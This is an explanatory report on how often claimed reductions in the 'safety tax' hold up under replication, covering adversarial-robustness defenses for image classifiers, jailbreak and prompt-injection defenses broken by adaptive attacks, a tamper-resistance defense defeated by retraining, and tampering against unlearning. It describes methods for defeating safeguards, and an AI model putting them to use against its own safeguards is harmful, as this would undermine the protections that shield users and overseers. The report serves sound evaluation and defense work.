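# How Often Claimed Reductions in the Safety Tax Survive Replication and Stronger Attacks

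## What a safety tax is and how a claimed reduction is tested

A safety tax is the loss of capability, helpfulness, quality or speed that a safety measure causes in an AI system. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may also start refusing harmless ones, and an image classifier hardened against doctored pictures may make more mistakes on ordinary ones. The size of the loss affects whether anyone adopts the measure. Since 2017, researchers have published many methods that they say provide safety with little or no such loss, and other teams have since tested some of them. Most of that work falls into four fields: making image classifiers robust to manipulated inputs, watermarking generated text and images, removing knowledge from language models (unlearning), and training language models to refuse.

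### From alignment tax to safety tax

The older name for a safety tax is "alignment tax", where alignment means the effort to make an AI system do what people intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano and notes that he credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it to mean the competence lost by insisting on an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and with a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness. According to the entry, reality is probably somewhere in between.

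In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the safety tax. They compared how language models of several sizes scored on tests with and without a long prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models clearly worse, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of predicting text, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. The researchers warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

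*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that training on human preferences lowered scores on public tests of question answering, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. The paper calls this an alignment tax. It also contains an early example of a claimed reduction. It reports that mixing in more training on the kind of text the models were first trained on greatly reduced the losses, and that human raters liked the answers as much as before.

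In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, later separated the performance tax from the cost of developing an aligned model and the delay before release. A model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores Z before alignment and a lower Z′ after it. Leike proposed measuring this tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs when answering to score Z again. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%, so a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike guessed that in a competitive market even 10% might be prohibitive. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises test scores.

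In the research literature, "safety tax" began with a narrower meaning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used it for the reasoning ability that a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. The phrase itself is older. The *alignment tax* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists an October 2024 post called "AI safety tax dynamics". The narrow sense has caught on to some degree, and Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give it its own subsection in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. But comparing image classifiers with chatbots requires the broader sense, in which reasoning is one of many things a safety measure can damage.

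### The two halves of a claim

Anyone who claims a low safety tax is claiming that a method reduces harm by a certain amount under attack and that it only slightly reduces utility, meaning whatever the method should leave intact. Each claim depends on a choice the claimant makes.

For the safety half, that choice is the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's parameters (white-box) to seeing only its final answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the attacker's computing effort to these assumptions. For image classifiers,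 the assumptions can be exact. The attacker may replace the original picture x with any altered picture x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a chosen measure of distance and ε is a small limit. One common choice of D measures the largest change to any single pixel.

How utility is measured depends on the field. In image classification, the measure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly. Carlini and colleagues ask every defense paper to report it, and point out that where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, any drop may be too much. Watermarking adds a hidden signal that lets a detector recognize machine-made text or images, and its tax is worse writing or worse images. Unlearning is supposed to delete some knowledge, the forget set, while sparing the rest, the retain set, and its tax is the general knowledge lost in the process. For refusal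 training, the tax is lost helpfulness, especially from over-refusal, when the model refuses harmless requests.

Some researchers fold both halves into one number. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, score unlearning as

score = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − R)

where W and W′ are a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after unlearning, G and G′ its general ability before and after, and R the accuracy of random guessing. A model that drops to guessing on the hazardous questions and loses nothing elsewhere scores 1. The untouched model scores 0. Half the weight in G goes to a test with long written answers, because multiple-choice questions do not reveal whether a model can still write. That precaution turned out to matter: of the eight methods they compared, the one that best withstood their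 attacks left models that often struggled with basic fluency.

A claimed reduction in the safety tax can fail on utility even if its safety result holds, and showing this doesn't require a stronger attack. SafeChain reported that training on its safety dataset did not hurt reasoning, but Huang and colleagues trained a model on a sample of the dataset, ran reasoning tests, and found that it did. Utility scores can also be sensitive to formatting. When Askell and colleagues changed the formatting of the Lambada test, the scores moved much more than they had with the alignment prompt. Finding no measurable loss on a single benchmark is therefore fairly weak evidence that a method preserves utility.

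### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The safety half, by contrast, usually fails because the original test was too easy. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made before the defense existed or without regard to it. Such tests take few resources to run, and everyone can run the same one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defense.

A defense can stop standard attacks on an image classifier without making the model more robust. These attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the model's error. Some defenses distort the gradient so that the attacks fail, but the images that fool the model are still as close to the original as they were before. Carlini and colleagues call this effect gradient masking. An attacker who understands it can adapt by estimating the direction from repeated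 queries to the model, or by targeting a different measure of error. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

Random testing does little to reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. But an attacker searches for those failures deliberately instead of sampling at random.

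Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks fitted to each defense, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. The team used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and chose whichever automated method seemed most likely to work on a given defense. It deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power because it was testing whether the defenses worked at all, not how much effort it takes to break them. Someone who only needs to deter casual misuse might care more about the effort required.

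A successful adaptive attack shows that a defense can be broken under the conditions tested. A failed attack proves less, because the attacker may not have been good enough, so a defense that has held up so far may still be broken by a stronger attack.

### Replications and retests

In a replication, another team repeats the original test to see whether it gets the same result. In a retest, another team applies a stronger attack or a broader utility measure than the original paper did. Other sciences use "replication" differently. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for rerunning a study with its original data and code, and "replication" for asking the same question with new data. When AI researchers download a defense and rerun its test, their work is closer to reproducibility in that sense.

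Repeating a published test can be enough to overturn a claim. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published test of RepNoise, a defense meant to stop people from retraining a freely downloadable model to give harmful answers. They kept the released model, code, data, settings and scoring, except that they shuffled the attacker's training data, which the original code had not done. Running this attack five times with different random seeds could be enough to make the defense fail. The worst run matters more for security than the average, because a real attacker can try five times and keep the most successful attempt.

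Randomness also makes small differences hard to interpret. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how language models respond to the same harmful prompts under different random seeds, and found that judging each prompt from a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts. For deployment decisions, the paper recommends at least ten answers per prompt, which it says gives 98% reliability. Two honest teams can therefore report somewhat different harm scores for the same model, and a gap of a few points between an original result and a later one may be due to chance.

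### How much of the gain is left

A retest rarely gives a plain yes or no, so it helps to ask what fraction of the reported safety gain is still there:

share of gain retained = (U − S) / (U − C)

U is the harm score of the undefended system, C is the defended system's score in the original test, and S is its score in the retest. In an invented example, attacks succeed 90% of the time against the undefended model (U), 10% against the defended model in the original test (C), and 50% in the retest (S). The claimed gain was 80 points and 40 remain, so the share retained is 40/80, or 50%.

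The harm score can be any measure a field uses, as long as higher means worse. Examples include how often doctored pictures fool a classifier, how often a detector misses watermarked text after someone edits it, and accuracy on questions about supposedly deleted knowledge. The raw scores are not comparable across these measures, but expressing results as a share makes them roughly comparable.

The formula is unreliable when the original gain was small, because the denominator is then small too and ordinary noise can change the result greatly. A stronger attack may also do more damage to the undefended system than the first test did. In that case, unless U is also measured under the stronger attack, the formula understates what the defense still contributes and can even give a negative share. The formula also covers only safety. A method could retain 100% of its safety gain while a broader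 test shows that it ruined the model's reasoning, so the loss of utility needs its own entry.

This report sorts claims into four outcomes. A gain *held* if at least 80% of it remained, was *reduced* if between 20% and 80% remained, and was *lost* if less than 20% remained. A claim is *untested* if no independent team has published a usable retest, and the lack of a retest is not evidence for or against the claim. The cut-offs are this report's own, and another author could reasonably choose different ones. They allow for some noise. In the invented case, the defended model's score could rise from 10% to 26% and the gain would still count as held.

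### Attacks outside the threat model

This assumes that the retest uses the kind of attack the defense was claimed to stop. Suppose a defense is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, and a later team fools the classifier with changes that are small under another. Carlini and colleagues regard that as useful research because it shows the defense may have limited practical value, but they don't count it as a break, since the defense was never claimed to resist such changes. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. The label is still accurate if a thief empties the safe with explosives.

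Out-of-scope attacks also need a separate count because U and C come from one kind of attack, and an S from another kind does not belong in the same fraction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots and similar systems, notes that success rates mean little without a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Counting out-of-scope attacks as losses would make authors who stated their limits look worse than they were, while ignoring these attacks would hide risks that users face.

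Deciding what is in scope takes some judgment. An attacker's knowledge of how the defense works should nearly always count, because security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design and that a defender may keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. If a paper promises to protect a downloadable model against misuse in general, then, as Qi and colleagues argue, every way of modifying the model is in scope. Scope is harder to judge when a limit appears in the experiments but not in the stated threat model. The RepNoise paper tested only a certain range of training speeds for the attacker, and acknowledged elsewhere that higher ones could break the defense. It seems fairest to treat such a limit as part of the claim if the paper acknowledges it, and otherwise as a gap in the test.

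Results from attacks outside a claim's threat model can still be evidence about the claim. Che and colleagues found that attacks that alter a model's internals tended to succeed on the same models as text-only attacks, and that retraining a model on a few examples usually did more damage than their best text attack. Users who can reach a model only through a chat window can't tamper with it in these ways, but the results of such tampering give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve.

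## Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020: the first mass retests

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may label a picture of a truck as a frog, even though a person may see no difference between the altered picture and the original. The limit on the size of the alteration, written ε, is called the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. This means the attacker may move each color value, which runs from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8.

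Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within the budget. Testers can't try every permitted alteration, so they run an attack and measure the share of pictures on which it fails. This share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the gap between measured and true robustness to three compromises in testing. First, testers allow only changes within a simple mathematical limit, although a real attacker may use any change that people overlook. Second, the attack tries to increase the loss, a smooth measure of the model's error, which is not always highest where the label changes. Third, the search may stop before it reaches the highest loss. A retest that keeps to a paper's stated limit can expose only the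 last two problems.

Most of the attacks in these papers are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

L is the loss for the correct label y, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. If a step moves the image outside the budget, Π moves it back inside.

### What the early defenses promised

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but an attacker who alters the pictures within the usual limits can reduce that to zero. Several early defenses appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy while giving up little on unaltered pictures. PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. Its reported robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked pictures, was 46%. Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a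 row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported robust accuracy was 80% when combined with training on attacked pictures. Bilateral adversarial training alters labels as well as pictures during training. Its reported robust accuracy was 66.9%, and the same model labeled 92.8% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Plain adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures, appeared to reduce ordinary accuracy more than the other defenses did. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported 45.8% robust accuracy for a model trained this way. Its ordinary accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% under normal training. If the other defenses worked, most of that eight-point safety tax was unnecessary.

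Between 2017 and 2020, four teams each retested many defenses of this kind. The teams overlapped, since Nicholas Carlini took part in three of the four retests.

### Ten detectors

Because labeling attacked pictures correctly had proved hard, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it.

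Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack, and six of the ten detectors did much worse against it than believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. One detector was a second network that read the classifier's internal layers. It caught 99% of the pictures from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. These false alarms are a detector's safety tax. Another detector accepted a picture only if it passed every test in a chain. Under the stronger attack, it rejected 92% of ordinary handwritten digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

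The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector had worked only because the border pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are almost always black. Standard attacks changed those pixels, and the detector picked up the change. The difference between original and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

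The most successful detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off (dropout) and rejects a picture if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered pictures. They then searched for pictures that fooled many of these randomized versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of those got past the detector. On CIFAR-10, the alterations had to be about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defense of the ten that was "not completely broken".

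*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on combined defenses, including a set of recent detectors used together, and finds that the combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their individual components.

### How a defense can hide the gradient

The next retest, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), covered defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It included the nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's threat model.

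A gradient can be unusable in three ways. The first is shattering, where the gradient does not exist or is wrong. Thermometer encoding causes this by turning a smooth range of color values into a staircase. Each step is flat, so a small change to a pixel usually changes nothing, and PGD has no gradient to follow. But the staircase still rises overall, so the model can still be attacked. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real staircase to get the model's answer, then calculated the gradient as if the staircase were a ramp. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. Robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0% with the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% with adversarial training added.

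A defense can also make gradients random. One defense enlarged each picture by a random amount and padded it at random before classification, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The paper proposing it tested attacks on small fixed sets of draws and reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, counting only pictures that the model had originally labeled correctly. It called an attack over many more draws "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only when the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

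The last kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, comes from very long calculations. PixelDefend's cleaning process is so long that a gradient passed back through it shrinks to nothing or grows without limit, and the PixelDefend paper described a direct attack through the whole system as too hard. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient of the cleaning step, and robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. The partial break was of Defense-GAN, a similar method, where their attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

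At this budget an undefended classifier has a robust accuracy of about zero, so the share of gain retained is the new robust accuracy divided by the reported one. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training retained 30/80, or about 38%, of its reported gain. Adversarial training alone scored 47% in the same retest, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Its developers had trained the encoded model against their own weak attack, which probably did little to protect it from stronger ones.

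Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a masked gradient that a reader can often find in a paper's own results:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the attacker's success, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

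The thermometer paper contained one of these signs. Images made to fool a different model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80%.

### Why adversarial training passed

Two of the nine ICLR defenses did not obfuscate their gradients, and both roughly kept their reported robust accuracy when retested. One was a variant of adversarial training that needed less compute. Its paper had claimed only 16% robust accuracy against perturbations half the usual size, and the retest found 15%. The other was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 47% in the retest, compared with the 45.8% they had measured.

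Their method poses training as a contest:

min_θ E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted alteration δ to a picture x that most increases the model's loss, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss on average. In practice, training runs PGD on every batch of pictures and updates the model on the altered versions. An attacker can still compute the gradient directly, because the defense changes only the parameters and adds no encoding, randomness or cleaning step.

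The approach depends on PGD finding nearly the worst alteration, and Mądry and colleagues tested whether it does. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not find much worse alterations. Their published results also lack the warning signs. A one-step attack left the CIFAR-10 model with 56.1% accuracy, seven steps of PGD with 50.0%, and twenty steps with 45.8%. Attacks built on another model did less damage than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their models.

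They also reported that robustness required a larger network, in addition to the loss of eight points of ordinary accuracy. Small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same label. They called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", a modest claim that was no doubt easier to defend. Athalye and colleagues added that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training against one measure of distance gave limited protection under others.

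### Thirteen defenses with better tests

After the early breaks, more defense papers tested against adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and weakened or broke every one. The set is not a random sample, because they picked each defense to illustrate a different idea, but they reported on every defense they picked and didn't select by outcome.

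One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, shows how little it can take. It combines several small networks and trains them to differ in how they rank the wrong labels, so that one alteration should not fool them all. Its authors reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. Nothing in the design hides the gradient. But their PGD attack had taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a search that began at the original picture could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues kept the authors' code and model and improved the attack bit by bit:

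| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original | 5% |
| The second attack repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

More than half the reported robustness disappeared after the changes in the first two rows, which altered only the settings. In the original results, the ensemble scored higher than a leading adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%), a clue that the main text did not mention.

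In other cases, the original test used an attack with the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector, which should reject altered pictures that fall into that class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and at first expected the defense to survive. But the developers' adaptive attack tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes, when an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier has wrongly chosen. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

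A third defense split the task among many networks and combined their answers like an error-correcting code. The original paper reported 57% accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation budget and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture uniformly gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper had cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the defense was not masking gradients. The retest reduced accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to below 5%.

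Several methods owed whatever robustness they kept to the models they were added to. Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others before classification, reported about 57% accuracy under its own adaptive attack when added to an adversarially trained model. That model scored 42.5% on its own, and the combination scored 43.9% in the retest. Mixup Inference therefore kept 77% of its robust accuracy relative to an undefended classifier, but only about a tenth of its gain over the model it was meant to improve, which is surely the fairer comparison.

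### Replies and checklists

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams whose defenses they had retested. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate. The verdicts are unusually secure because the people with the most reason to object agreed with them. The replies to Athalye and colleagues in 2018 were more about scope. One team, whose ImageNet defenses rebuilt pictures from patches of clean ones, said the approach might hold up better against an attacker without complete information about the patching. Another said its detection method was never intended as a defense.

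Retesting also became easier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors, even after asking for it, and had to rebuild those methods themselves. A rebuilt defense can be weaker than the original, which leaves a little doubt about those results. By 2020, code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request.

Each retest came with advice on testing. Carlini and Wagner asked authors to use strong attacks, show that a fully informed attacker fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and release their code. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a long checklist in a public document that others could amend. Authors did use it, and a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item in an appendix. Its entry on adaptive attacks lists one attack built for the defense and two general-purpose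 ones. An author can complete that entry without trying hard to break their own method, and a reader of the appendix can't easily tell.

### AutoAttack and its 49 cases

Croce and Hein (2020) observed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test for any new defense.

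Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best picture found so far. One uses the standard loss, whose gradient shrinks toward zero as the model's confidence approaches 100%. Multiplying a model's internal scores by a large constant produces that confidence without changing any label, and rounding then reduces the gradient to zero. The other version uses a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels. The third attack looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, so hiding the gradient doesn't affect it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The variety mattered because one model had a robust accuracy of 89% under the first attack and 0% under the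 second.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, from papers at recent leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. In most of the others it was between about two and five points, which is roughly the drop to expect when a sound defense is tested with a somewhat better search. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. Robust accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of models with random components, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The count leaves out defenses that nobody could check because their authors never replied or could not supply a model or code.

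An AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an attack designed for the defense may lower it further. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can replace one designed for the defense, and results on the k-Winners-Take-All defense support this. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the loss jump unpredictably. An adversarially trained version had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but 0.16% under the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built by hand.

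The 49 cases are also evidence about the safety tax, because Croce and Hein list each model's ordinary accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison at a budget of 8/255, six had an ordinary accuracy above 90%, and all six lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy in the retest. Of the sixteen with an ordinary accuracy below 89%, only one lost more than 6 points. The models that seemed to avoid the tax were mostly the ones whose robustness had been overstated. For example, bilateral adversarial training had an ordinary accuracy of 92.8%, but its robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Plain adversarial training had a lower ordinary accuracy, 87.1%, but kept a robust accuracy of 44.0%.

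*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. The loss in many attacks has two parts, one that lowers the score of the correct label and one that raises the score of the best wrong label. In some models the first part is so much steeper that it outweighs the second and misdirects the search. The usual signs of obfuscated gradients do not reveal this. Ma and colleagues attacked the two parts separately before combining them, and in 6 of 17 adversarially trained models this lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points beyond the best single existing attack. Bilateral adversarial training was among the models with a strong imbalance. They found that a major cause of the imbalance was label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct label.

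## Image classifiers since 2020: which gains held

Adversarial training mostly held up in the early retests, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points. Researchers have since made that loss much smaller, and most of the improvement has held up so far. The best record of it is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model and list a lower robust accuracy if another evaluation has found one. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, so that authors don't simply tune their defenses to AutoAttack.

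These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and the synthetic images are extra training images made by a generative model.

| Model | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | – | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
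| Adversarial training, stopped early | 2020 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Adversarial training, much larger network | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| The same large network with extra data | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Large network, 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Larger network still, 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The model in the last row currently leads the list, which has no entries newer than 2024. Its ordinary accuracy is only 1.1 points below the normally trained model's. This slightly understates the gap, because the leader is a far larger network, and a normally trained network of that size would probably score above 94.8%. An attacker can still fool the leader on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

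### Where the gains came from

TRADES makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts. One is its error on unaltered pictures. The other is the share of pictures that it labels correctly but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change would flip the answer. For a task with two classes, training minimizes

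E[ φ(f(X)·Y) + max_{X′} φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ]

Y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and the sign of the score f(X) is the model's answer. The loss φ is high when the value inside it is negative, so the first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes answers that change under some permitted alteration X′ of X. Lowering λ strengthens the second term, which favors robustness over ordinary accuracy. In a toy example where the correct label alternates over very narrow stripes, a λ close to zero produces a classifier that gives every input the same label, so no attacker can change its answer, but it is wrong half the time.

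The TRADES paper reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points more than adversarial training had scored in the 2018 retest. TRADES scores 53.1% on RobustBench, about 93% of the reported figure.

The TRADES result held under attack, but its ten-point advantage over plain adversarial training came mostly from when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust error of plain adversarial training on test pictures. It fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. The TRADES paper's figure of 43.4% came from a model saved early, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. With both methods stopped at their best point, their robust error was almost the same. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping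 alone could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms, though they chose the stopping point using the test pictures, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

Later training methods have brought some further gains. TRADES and the original adversarially trained model used the same network design. The best RobustBench entry with that design and no extra or synthetic data is from 2022 and reaches 58.0%. New loss functions seem to matter less once data is plentiful. A 2024 entry with a new loss function scores 67.7%, compared with 67.3% for a 2023 entry with the same network and number of synthetic images.

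Extra training data helped more than a larger network did. The 2020 entries for the much larger network come from a study by Gowal and colleagues, who trained it with and without extra data. The extra data raised both ordinary accuracy, by 5.8 points, and robust accuracy, by 8.7. Size alone helped little, since without extra data the largest network in the study beat the next largest by 0.3 points of robust accuracy, although with extra data it beat a much smaller one by 3.1.

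Robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose by about 30 points between the 2018 and 2024 entries. Early stopping accounts for roughly nine of those points, better training methods for five, and larger networks and more data for sixteen. This split is crude because it depends on the order in which the changes are added, but it suggests that part of the safety tax has moved from accuracy to computing. Reaching the higher accuracy requires generating 300 million images, training on attacked versions of them, and running a much larger network.

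### Is the accuracy cost unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy may be inherent in making a classifier robust, and proved this for an artificial task. Each example in the task has one strong feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each barely related to the label. The average of the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes.

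Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. In the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, it can make a mistake at most a fifth of the time, so it must usually side with the weak features. The attacker now takes an example whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. To the classifier this looks exactly like one of those 5% of cases, so it sides with the weak features again and is usually wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

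δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that pictures of different classes are well separated in real datasets. Hongyang Zhang, who was also first author on the TRADES paper, was one of them. They measured this separation in four datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair from different classes differs by 0.212 in at least one color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual budget lets an attacker change each value by up to 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, the gap was at least about three times the budget in all four datasets.

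If classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacker who moves the picture by less than r leaves it within r of the right class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. But this classifier has to know every possible picture of each class, and the proof doesn't show how to train one. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which produced classifiers that did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout narrowed that gap.

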